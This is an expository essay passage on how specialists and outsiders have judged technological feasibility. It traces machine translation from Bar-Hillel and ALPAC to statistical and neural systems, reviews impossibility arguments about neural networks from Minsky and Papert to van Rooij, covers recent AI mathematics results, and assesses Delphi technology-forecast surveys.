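By 1958 the United States was spending about $1.5 million a year on machine translation research, and about 150 people worked on it, according to a survey by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960). Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, became the first full-time researcher in the field when MIT hired him in 1951, and he organised the conference that converted Dostert. He was an unusual specialist because, by his own account, he never wrote a translation program or worked with a group that designed one.

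In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), an appendix to the survey, Bar-Hillel used the example sentence "The box was in the pen," which describes where a boy called John finally found his toy box. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Most languages have different words for the two, so a translator has to choose.

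Grammar doesn't help, because either kind of pen can follow "in the". Nearby words aren't reliable either. A program that chose the writing tool whenever it saw "inkstand" would be right about "The pen was in the inkstand" and wrong about "The inkstand was in the pen". People get John's sentence right because they know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen. This was also Bar-Hillel's answer to Weaver. He agreed that enough context settles a word's meaning, but only for a reader who already knows how the world works.

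Colleagues usually responded that somebody could put this knowledge into the machine. Bar-Hillel answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical" because there is no end to the facts that people know. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine and so on. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them. Bar-Hillel conceded that a machine might be able to do this too, but said that nobody had seriously proposed how. He concluded that machines could not translate as well as a qualified person.

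Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might not contain any. He thought this didn't matter, because even an occasional one meant a human editor had to check everything. That is a very high standard, since human translators also make mistakes. But his aim was the practical one of getting the field to stop waiting for full automation and start building translation centres where people corrected machine output.

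Bar-Hillel's confidence varied. In places he ruled out full automation only for the "foreseeable future", but he also wrote that no "existing or imaginable" program could choose the right meaning of "pen" in his example. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that the quality of unaided machine translation "will never approach" that of qualified translators, even for scientific texts. His prediction about the foreseeable future held for about half a century, but his 1962 prediction turned out to be wrong.

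### What the ALPAC committee measured

The US agencies that funded most of the research wanted advice on whether to continue, so in 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Its chairman was John Pierce, a Bell Labs engineer best known for his work on communications satellites. The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected* accurately describes him as "a non-linguist", but his committee included the linguist Eric Hamp, the psychologist John Carroll, the computer scientist Alan Perlis, and two people who had worked on machine translation, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger. Another linguist, Charles Hockett, resigned before the writing began. Oettinger (1963) had already agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique.

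ALPAC examined a US Air Force centre in Ohio that machine-translated about 100,000 words of Russian a day and had people correct the output. In one set of tests, readers used different versions of the same documents. With uncorrected machine output in physics, they were 10% less accurate and 21% slower than with a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Correcting the output reduced the loss of comprehension to 13% in physics, but only from 25% to 23% in the earth sciences.

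The corrected translations weren't cheap either:

| Source of translation | Cost per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| Air Force, by its own translators | $40 |
| Air Force, by machine with human correction | $36 |
| Air Force, by outside contractors | $33 |
| Joint Publications Research Service, human translators | $16 |

The first three prices are per 1,000 Russian words and the last is per 1,000 English words, a slightly shorter text. The machine's price, however, leaves out overheads and equipment. The human service was also faster, guaranteeing 50 pages in 15 days, while the Air Force system took an average of 109 days per document. In the committee's own experiment, correcting machine output took as long as translating from scratch, which weakened the case for Bar-Hillel's plan as well as for full automation.

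The committee also concluded that nobody needed more translation. The government's human translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation and had spent about $20 million over ten years trying to mechanise it.

This evidence concerns cost and usefulness in the mid-1960s. The report's judgment about feasibility was narrower than the verdict of impossibility that people often remember. It found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human help and that "none is in immediate prospect". It called a sudden breakthrough "very unlikely" but acknowledged that nobody could rule it out. The report also quoted what may be the best forecast in this history, from Victor Yngve, a researcher at MIT. He accepted the report's view of current systems but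 was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible and economical. He refused to guess when, because it depended on basic knowledge that nobody had yet.

The committee was right about general scientific text, which computers couldn't translate well for decades. Narrow subjects were easier, and from 1977 a Canadian system called METEO translated weather bulletins from English into French every day. The committee was worse at judging demand. Asked about translation for the government, it dismissed requests for more free translations, saying that demand for almost anything free is insatiable. Computers eventually provided free translation, and people now use it for messages, menus and web pages that nobody would have paid to have translated.

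The report recommended supporting computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science. Pierce later proposed $2.5–3 million a year for it, after the academy's science policy committee worried that the report might end funding for computational linguistics as well as machine translation. Machine translation lost most of its American support. According to The Scientist, funding was "abruptly cut off", and the National Science Foundation gave the subject no further attention until 1985. Nelson (1967) reported in Science that a small number of institutions still had projects running, including the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. Funders had reasonable grounds to stop paying for the systems of the day, but those grounds weren't evidence about whether a different method would work.

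### The method from speech recognition

In the late 1980s, Peter Brown, Robert Mercer and several colleagues at IBM developed a different method. They came from an adjacent field, speech recognition, where they worked in a group led by Frederick Jelinek. They knew a great deal about probability and language data but weren't translation researchers. Pierce had also scorned speech recognition in a 1969 letter.

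The group returned to Weaver's codebreaking idea. To translate a French sentence f, the computer imagines that somebody first thought of an English sentence e and that f is a garbled version of it. It then looks for the most probable original. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(e\mid f)=\frac{P(e)\,P(f\mid e)}{P(f)}$$

The French sentence is fixed, so $P(f)$ is the same for every candidate and doesn't affect the choice. The computer therefore picks

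$$\hat{e}=\arg\max_{e}\;P(e)\,P(f\mid e)$$

$P(e)$ is the probability that someone would write the English sentence, and $P(f\mid e)$ is the probability that a translator would produce this French sentence from it. A speech recogniser solves the same problem, with sounds in place of the French.

Separating the two probabilities lets each correct the other's mistakes. The figures below, for the French sentence "J'ai faim", are invented:

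| English candidate | P(e) | P(f given e) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| I have hunger | 0.00000001 | 0.2 | 0.000000002 |
| I am hungry | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.0000001 |
| I am happy | 0.00002 | 0.000001 | 0.00000000002 |

"I am hungry" scores 50 times higher than the next best candidate. "I have hunger" matches the French word for word, but English speakers hardly ever say it, and "I am happy" is good English but a bad match for the French.

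The group estimated $P(e)$ by counting how often each English word follows the two words before it. They estimated $P(f\mid e)$ from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Suppose the computer has "the house" paired with "la maison" and "the flower" paired with "la fleur". At first it treats "house" as equally likely to produce "la" or "maison". But "la" also appears in the other pair, which contains "the" but not "house", so "la" more likely comes from "the", and "maison" from "house". The computer adjusts its estimates this way across the whole collection and repeats the process until they settle, without anyone having to write a dictionary or grammar rules.

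In 1988 the group submitted a paper to COLING, the main international conference on computational linguistics. One anonymous reviewer wrote that Weaver had suggested the statistical approach in 1949 and that everyone had recognised it as mistaken by 1950. The reviewer added that "the crude force of computers is not science" and that the paper was beyond the scope of the conference, but the organisers accepted it.

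Specialists did have reasons for doubt. In a trial published in 1990, the group's system acceptably translated fewer than half of 73 short test sentences. In US government tests in the early 1990s, IBM's system scored higher for fluency than Systran, a leading commercial program built on hand-written rules, but lower for accuracy. The reviewer, however, had relied on a verdict from 1950, when computers were far slower and nobody had millions of words of matching text in machine-readable form. An old judgment that a method doesn't work may hold only for the equipment of the time.

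The outsiders were right about the method. Statistical systems became the standard approach in research, and in 2006 Google launched a translation service based on one. But besides making a prediction, Brown and his colleagues built and tested a system, and they were specialists themselves by the time the method had clearly succeeded. Their success is better evidence that skills can carry over from a neighbouring field than that outsiders forecast well.

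### What current systems can do

The IBM method didn't solve Bar-Hillel's problem. Its model of English evaluated the word after "in the" using only those two words, so it couldn't take John's toy box into account. IBM's researchers got useful translations by accepting that some would be wrong, much as Weaver had suggested.

Neural networks, which Google adopted for translation in 2016, use far more context, estimating each word of the translation from the whole source sentence and the words already chosen. Today's large language models learn from enormous amounts of ordinary text as well as from translations. To predict that text, they have to learn a lot about the world, including which objects fit inside others.

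Bar-Hillel was probably right that good translation needs such knowledge. His argument failed because it assumed that people would have to write it down, or at least specify how a machine should infer it. Training on text makes this unnecessary. Current models can easily translate his sentence, but it is no longer a fair test because linguists have discussed it so often that the answer is in the training data.

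The best evidence on quality comes from the annual competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), where people score human and machine translations of the same new texts. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, re-examined the competitions in which annotators marked individual errors. The human translation ranked first for five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but for none of the three in 2024. Some of the human translations were poor. Depending on the language pair, 19% to 87% of the human-translated passages contained at least one marked error.

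The 2025 competition was larger and used harder texts. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that professional annotators judged translations for 16 language pairs. Human translations were available for 15 of these, and reached the top group in only six. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest system overall, matched or beat the human translation in ten. The annotators' average scores for some of the pairs, out of 100, were:

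| Language pair | Human translation | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 |
| English to Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 |
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 |
| English to Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 |

Each row had its own annotators, so scores in different rows aren't comparable. Human translators were still clearly better in Icelandic and Estonian, which have relatively few speakers and little text for systems to learn from. A lack of text doesn't fully explain the results, though, because the best system also beat the human translation in Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal that has very little text online for its number of speakers.

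The machine's narrow win in Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, is not evidence that machines can match human translators. Kocmi and colleagues call machine translation into Maasai "largely unusable", and systems often wrote Swahili instead. The human translation also scored badly, and annotators agreed with each other less than for most other languages, so the test may also have been faulty. Many systems similarly wrote Standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic.

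Early forecasters were most pessimistic about literature. Time's *Translation Trouble* reported that Bar-Hillel had given up all hope of an acceptable machine translation of a real work of literature. In 2025, literary texts got the highest scores of any type. But the English text was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan fiction site, and the organisers had selected news and speech for difficulty, but not literary texts. Annotators who look for errors can also give a high score to a translation that is correct but dull. The human translators were professionals, but their work hadn't necessarily been edited as a published novel would be. The result shows that machines can translate a story accurately, but it is much weaker evidence that they can translate a great novel well.

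Systems have improved since then. The AI company Cohere, in *North Small Translate* (2026), describes an older WMT test as mostly "solved" by the best systems and the 2026 test as significantly harder. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used an automatic judge to rank the 2026 entries across 21 language pairs. Translations that people had post-edited ranked highest on average, while those that people had written from scratch ranked around the middle. This result fits Bar-Hillel's view that every translation centre should have a human editor. Automatic judges can be badly wrong, however. In 2025 they ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first for nearly every language pair, but human annotators placed it considerably lower.

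## Judgments of neural networks from other parts of science

Since the 1960s, mathematicians, a philosopher, a physicist, linguists and cognitive scientists have made impossibility arguments about neural networks, which now translate well. Some of these arguments rest on correct theorems, but a theorem about an idealised machine may not apply to the machines people build.

A neural network consists of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and applies a rule, such as outputting 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 if it doesn't. A training procedure gives the network examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Units between the input and the output form hidden layers, and today's language models have dozens of layers and billions of weights.

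### What Minsky and Papert proved

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell, developed the perceptron, a neural network with only one layer of trainable weights, in the late 1950s. In 1958 the New York Times reported that the US Navy, which funded the work, expected a machine that would walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. Minsky and Papert (1969) responded to such hopes with a mathematical analysis in *Perceptrons*. Marvin Minsky was hardly an outsider, since he had built a neural network machine as a student in 1951, but by 1969 he and Seymour Papert were leading figures in a rival approach to AI, in which people wrote the rules.

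The simplest task that defeats a single-layer perceptron is exclusive-or, which means outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A unit with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and threshold $\theta$ outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta$, so it has to meet four conditions:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Correct output | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 \le \theta$ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | $w_1 > \theta$ |
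| 0 | 1 | 1 | $w_2 > \theta$ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | $w_1 + w_2 \le \theta$ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$. Because $\theta$ is not negative, $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so the last condition fails. No suitable weights exist, so training cannot find them.

A hidden layer of two units solves the problem. An "or" unit outputs 1 if $x_1 + x_2 > 0.5$, and an "and" unit outputs 1 if $x_1 + x_2 > 1.5$. The output unit subtracts the second value from the first and outputs 1 if the difference exceeds 0.5. The difference is 1 − 0 = 1 with one input on, 1 − 1 = 0 with both on, and 0 − 0 = 0 with neither on.

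Most of the book concerns stronger perceptrons, in which each input to the final sum can be any function of several points in a picture. Minsky and Papert asked how many points these functions must depend on. To compute parity, which is whether the number of black points is odd, at least one function must depend on every point in the picture. Parity depends only on how many points are black, so averaging the weights over every rearrangement of the points leaves the answers correct. The sum then depends only on m, the number of black points. If no function depends on more than k points, the sum is a polynomial in m of degree at most k. It must exceed the threshold for odd m but not for even m, so in a picture of n points it crosses the threshold n times. A polynomial of degree k can cross at most k times, so k must be at least n.

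A perceptron whose functions each depend on only a small patch of the picture can't determine whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece. A long figure in two pieces can be drawn so that a change at either end joins them but changes at both ends leave it in two pieces, as in the exclusive-or problem. No patch covers both ends, so each change adds a fixed amount to the sum. If either amount is enough to pass the threshold, the two together must pass it as well, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. Using functions that depend on scattered points instead of patches doesn't help much, because the number of points they need still grows without limit as the picture gets larger.

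Minsky and Papert knew that networks with hidden layers could compute functions such as exclusive-or, but nobody had a good way to train them. Training a single-layer perceptron is guaranteed to find suitable weights if any exist, and Minsky and Papert saw no reason to expect a similar guarantee for networks with several layers. They called it an important research problem to explain or reject "our intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile". According to the university course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, funding agencies heard only that perceptrons don't work, and many people came to believe that no neural network could compute exclusive-or.

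The hunch was wrong. In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, popularised backpropagation, which uses calculus to work out how changing each weight in every layer would affect the error. It lacks the guarantee that Minsky and Papert were looking for, but it usually works well. When Minsky and Papert reissued their book in 1988, they still doubted that backpropagation would scale up from toy problems.

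They were right that parity is difficult for neural networks, though most useful tasks aren't much like it. A hidden layer of n units can compute the parity of n inputs, but Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah showed in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) that standard training can fail to find the weights with only a few dozen inputs.

### Dreyfus and the optimists

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher then at MIT, attacked rule-based AI in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. Some researchers' predictions were easy to attack. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a political scientist by training who had helped found the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. Dreyfus pointed to a pattern of early success, grand claims, unexpected difficulty and disappointment. He thought the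 difficulties came from treating thought as rule-following. People use context to resolve ambiguity and notice what matters without checking every possibility. Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write rules for either ability.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, class Dreyfus's critique of AI as the judgment of a non-expert, which they think makes its accuracy more impressive. Dreyfus correctly predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade, and he gave the right reasons, especially the trouble programs would have with ambiguous language. His main error was to suggest that AI was close to a permanent limit, because he did not foresee that researchers would find other methods. In 1965 he also wrote that no program could play even amateur chess, which was a fair description at the time, but a program beat him two years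 later. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, relying mostly on the kind of massive search that Dreyfus thought could not replace human insight.

Neural networks avoid much of Dreyfus's criticism because nobody has to write their rules. He had acknowledged this by 1992, but argued that a network would generalise as people do only if it shared our needs, desires and emotions and had a humanlike body. Language models have since learned a great deal of common sense without any of these, although they learned it from text written by people with bodies.

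When Dreyfus made his predictions about AI in 1965, he had no record in the field, and the experts disagreed with him. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that there were good reasons to reject his predictions, but that doing so would still have been a mistake. They don't recommend trusting outsiders in general, but think that AI researchers should at least have become less certain and checked whether the cycle he described continued.

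Some outsiders were far too optimistic. The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more probably than not exist before the end of the century. He expected it to use something like a neural network, so he was right about the method. Hinton, a specialist in neural networks but not in medicine, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The New York Times reported that by 2025 the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only the reading of images, which is just part of a radiologist's job, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

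### Penrose and Gödel's theorem

Claims about what machines understand are much harder to test than predictions about what they will do. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man in a closed room who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without understanding a word. He argued that a program could likewise behave as if it understood and still understand nothing. No performance by a computer could refute him, because he had already accepted that a program could behave this way.

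Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist at Oxford, argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that human mathematical understanding is not a computation, so no computer could fully match it. He started from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. It applies to any consistent formal system F that covers basic arithmetic, where a formal system is a set of axioms and rules that a computer could apply. For each such system, there is a true sentence about whole numbers, G(F), that F cannot prove. Penrose added that mathematicians can see that G(F) is true. If F could prove everything a mathematician could ever establish, it would therefore have to prove G(F), which contradicts the theorem.

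Critics mostly attacked the added premise. All that Gödel's reasoning establishes is a conditional:

$$\text{if } F \text{ is consistent, then } G(F) \text{ is true}$$

F itself can prove this conditional. To go further than F, mathematicians would have to know that F is consistent, and nobody could be expected to know that about a system as complicated as their own brain. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected that a program that simulated a mathematician might be too long for anyone to grasp. Solomon Feferman, a logician who had some sympathy for Penrose's view of mathematical thought, found technical errors in the second book and did not think the argument worked. Turing had answered an earlier version in 1947. He said that Gödel's theorem limits machines that never make mistakes, but that a machine could be allowed to make mistakes, as mathematicians do.

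Penrose's argument makes fewer testable predictions than it seems to. Nearly every theorem in mathematics journals can be proved within standard formal systems, and Gödel's theorem doesn't stop a computer from finding those proofs. A computer proof of a famous conjecture therefore wouldn't weaken the logical argument, but it would count against the expectation that matters for feasibility, which is that machines can't do original mathematics because they lack insight.

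### Chomsky and language models

The linguist Noam Chomsky, who has studied grammar since the 1950s, judges language models from an adjacent field. In *The False Promise of ChatGPT*, a New York Times essay, Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull (2023) argued that these models differ fundamentally from the human mind. They wrote that children learn a grammar from little data, while the models need enormous amounts. They also argued that the models can't explain why human languages have the form they do, because the models can learn languages that no human could acquire. Finally, they argued that the models can describe and predict but can't identify what could not be the case, which they consider necessary for explanation.

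The article makes at least one specific prediction, which is that because the models can't explain the rules of syntax, they may well take "John is too stubborn to talk to" to mean that John won't talk to anyone, when it means that nobody can reason with him. Readers tried the sentence on ChatGPT and got the correct meaning.

The claim about impossible languages has been better tested. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) took about 100 million words of English and altered them in ways no human language allows. One version shuffled the words, and another placed a verb's ending exactly four words after the verb. They trained a small model from scratch on each version. The models learned ordinary English more efficiently than the altered versions, so they do not learn everything equally easily. Yang and colleagues (2025) extended the test to twelve languages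 in *Anything Goes?* and found that the models separated real from impossible languages well but not completely. The models therefore share some human preferences, though probably not for the reasons Chomsky would give.

Chomsky and his co-authors were right that language models use far more data than children do. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while the largest models train on trillions. This makes the models poor evidence about how children learn, but it doesn't limit what the models can do if the text exists. In 2023 the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Chomsky's, arguing that the models had learned syntax without any built-in grammar and so undermined Chomsky's theory. They disagree mostly about how to explain human language, and either could be right without changing any forecast about AI.

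### A proof about learning

Iris van Rooij, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, and five co-authors claimed something much stronger in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They offered a mathematical proof that nobody can create human-like AI by learning from data in any feasible amount of time. They imagine an engineer who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes and wants a program A that does slightly better than guessing:

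$$\Pr_{s\sim D}\big[A(s)\in B_s\big]\;\ge\;\frac{|B_s|}{|B|}+\varepsilon$$

Here s is a situation drawn from the distribution D, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours a person might show in s. The fraction is the chance that a random guess looks human, and $\varepsilon$ is the required improvement over that chance.

If a fast method could always find such a program when one existed, people could use it to distinguish data that some short program predicts perfectly from data on which no short program beats chance. Computer scientists have proved that making this distinction is as hard as any problem in a large class called NP, which includes many scheduling and routing problems. Nearly all of them believe that some problems in NP have no fast solution method, so there is probably no fast learning method that always works either. Van Rooij and her co-authors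 conclude that systems built in the next few decades will be at best "decoys" that look human-like without being so.

Michael Guerzhoy, who teaches machine learning at the University of Toronto, disputed this in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). The proof requires the learning method to work on every possible distribution, including ones designed to be unlearnable, but an engineer only needs it to work on human behaviour. For example, no fast method can learn to predict well-encrypted data, but that doesn't make English unlearnable. Guerzhoy adds that any repaired proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the patterns that particular learning methods find easily.

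I think this objection succeeds.

 

That judgment is about the proof, not about whether human-like AI is possible. The theorem leaves that question open because nobody has shown that human behaviour is an easy case. But language models already predict what people write next far better than chance, which is hard to reconcile with human behaviour being one of the unlearnable cases. A defender could reply that the theorem concerns how the required resources grow with the size of the situation, and that this growth will eventually become unmanageable. The theorem doesn't specify the size at which this would happen, so engineers can't test the claim by building any particular system.

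### What mathematicians expected

Mathematicians know better than AI researchers how hard a mathematical problem is, but they have no special knowledge of how quickly AI will improve. In November 2024 the research organisation Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, a set of original problems that take researchers in the right specialty hours or days. Leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* reported that Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, called the problems "extremely challenging" and expected that AI would not solve them for at least several years.

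| Date | FrontierMath result |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | leading models solve under 2% |
| April 2025 | o4-mini solves about 20% |
| October 2025 | at least one model has solved each of 57% of the problems |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro solves 50% of Tiers 1–3 and 38% of the harder Tier 4 |
| September 2026 | at least one model has solved every Tier 4 problem |

The April 2025 figure, from Scientific American, prompted Epoch to commission Tier 4, 50 more problems meant to challenge even academic mathematicians. The next two rows come from Epoch AI and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The last comes from a Chinese news report, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). The rows aren't strictly comparable, because counting every problem that any model has ever solved gives a higher figure than a single model's score. Even so, models beat the hardest tier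 less than two years after the original set launched, so Tao's estimate of "several years" was too long.

The scores need careful interpretation because, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, a model has to submit only a final answer, not a proof, and OpenAI paid for the problems and has access to some of them. That access doesn't seem to have helped much, because GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems withheld from OpenAI and 25% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The model apparently solved one problem by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the work.

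Around the same time as the launch, Epoch AI asked several leading mathematicians when AI might do most mathematical research without human help. All of them thought it possible in principle. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed about ten years, reasoning only that it wouldn't happen within one year and almost certainly would within a hundred. He gave little weight to colleagues who said machines would never really understand mathematics, because strong chess players had told him the same about chess. Tao thought it very unlikely within three or four years, and expected a long period of collaboration between people and AI first. In 2025 *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?*, an essay from the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, called the prospect of a machine winning the medal "reassuringly distant".

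Progress since then has been much faster than most of these judgments suggest. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow (Computational Complexity, 2026). The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread, is even more famous. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described it as no closer to being solved, despite an AI result on a related problem. By October an AI had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis (Quanta Magazine, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026).

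On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the code proves the hypothesis. The same day, a human author's 940-page draft proof appeared, and within hours readers using AI reported problems in it.

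Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, which is the kind of collaboration Tao expected to come first. But in October OpenAI had released hundreds of results, most of them from a single prompt, so little human guidance can have gone into those. Tao's doubts about AI proving theorems already look too strong, though his three or four years aren't over and research also involves choosing questions and explaining answers. The Riemann proof also counts against Chomsky's claim that such models can't say what could not be the case, since a proof of this kind shows that something is impossible.

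### Where doubts about reliability still hold

In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall", partly because the models made confident mistakes. The models have improved since then, but they still make such mistakes. In September 2026 the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026) gave OpenAI's new model GPT-6.1 Sol a hallucination rate of 54%, down from 60% for the version released a week earlier. This means that when the model failed to answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 54% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know.

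An unreliable model can still produce reliable mathematics, because the proof checker Lean rejects any proof with a faulty step. The model can fail thousands of times as long as it succeeds once. Most work outside mathematics and programming has no such checker, so success at proving theorems is weaker evidence that models will do well in medicine or law than it may seem.

Even in mathematics, a correct proof isn't always usable. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five systems ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved in at most 12 pages, and thirty experts graded the answers. The best system solved nine. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, but only four of its ten solutions had adequate citations, and the experts found the writing generally weak. One system was built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Every answer it gave contained major errors,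 even though graders deducted points for wrong answers to encourage systems to leave problems blank.

Tao pointed out in a 2026 lecture that companies announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows how often AI systems succeed. Collections of scientists' blunders have a similar gap, because they don't report how many judgments scientists made in total. To measure a success rate for AI, Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, chose 68 unsolved problems associated with Paul Erdős and had five AI models work on each without human help, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other models solved none. Results on a $300 budget are a poor guide to what months of expert guidance and far more computing can achieve, but $300 is closer to what most mathematicians could afford to spend.

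## Surveys and tournaments that compare judges inside and outside a field

Testing whether specialists or outsiders are right more often requires asking both groups the same questions before anyone knows the answers. Governments have surveyed experts about future technologies since the early 1970s, and psychologists and economists have scored experts' judgments about political events, experiments and research proposals. But the published checks of the technology surveys mostly group all respondents together, and the studies that separate insiders from outsiders mostly cover other subjects.

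### Specialists expect technologies sooner

In a Delphi survey, researchers send a group of experts the same questionnaire at least twice. Respondents typically read a description of a technology and estimate when it will exist. In the second round, they see a summary of everybody's answers and can change their own. In many of these surveys, respondents also rate how well they know each topic, so researchers can compare specialists with everyone else.

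*Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) compares respondents by how much they thought they knew about each topic, using a German survey from 1993 and an Austrian one from 1998. The more respondents thought they knew about a topic, the more optimistic they were about it. Among those who rated their own knowledge highest, people in business were more optimistic than people in universities or public administration. In Tichy's view, specialists are more optimistic because they are involved in the work and underestimate how hard it is to turn an invention into a product and get people to use it. The optimism was strongest for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering innovations, where technical knowledge probably helps least.

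A difference between two groups' answers can't show which group was right, so it can't establish that this optimism is a bias, as Tichy calls it. Suppose specialists expect a new battery in 2005 and other respondents expect it in 2010. If it arrives in 2012, the specialists were too optimistic by more than the others, but if it arrives in 2004, even the specialists were slightly too pessimistic. In 2002 it was too early to check most such dates. *A Consideration of Data Characteristics in the Technology Forecast* (Kuwahara, 1993) found that respondents to the Japanese survey published in 1992, on which the Germans modelled theirs, had dated 79% of the topics between 2001 and 2010.

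Tichy recommends panels that mix top specialists with people who know less about the topic. Kondo and Hiromatsu (1997), in *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology*, concluded from Japan's survey that panels made up only of experts would be more reliable. Tichy and Kondo and Hiromatsu all wrote before most of the forecast dates, so they disagreed about what makes a good panel without much of a track record to support either view.

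### What became of the forecasts

Brandes (2009), in *The UK technology foresight programme*, checked a British Delphi survey from the mid-1990s. The respondents had expected about two thirds of its statements to come true by 2004, but by 2006 only a fraction had. This result covers the whole panel. British specialists were probably even further off, because German and Austrian specialists were more optimistic than their colleagues, but this inference combines surveys from different countries.

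Japan has the longest record, with a survey roughly every five years since 1971. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that twelve expert panels reviewed the 4,320 topics in the first five surveys and judged that about 70% had come true at least partly.

"In part" covers a lot. It includes topics where only some of the description had come true, and topics that had come true from one point of view but not from another. Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) separates full from partial success about 20 years after each survey:

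| Survey | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The 1992 survey's success rate is 10% or 68%, depending on whether the middle column counts as success. Later surveys included more basic science, so the fall in full successes doesn't prove that forecasters got worse. It is also unclear how many topics were late, because the surveys looked up to 30 years ahead. The panels often couldn't say exactly when a topic had come true, so they didn't compare the expected year with the actual one. Topics that respondents expected early came true more often, but they had also had more time.

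Some individual forecasts are easier to judge. In 1992 respondents expected an HIV vaccine in 2003 and drugs that stop cancer from spreading to be in practical use by 2007. Respondents in every later survey have postponed the date for the cancer drugs, and those in 2009 expected clinical use in 2032, so cancer researchers have had much the same trouble as fusion researchers.

Respondents can also be too pessimistic. Just before researchers announced in February 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep from an adult cell, a Japanese panel expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. Yokoo blames the practice of publishing the median answer as the forecast, because a few people who see a breakthrough coming have almost no effect on the median.

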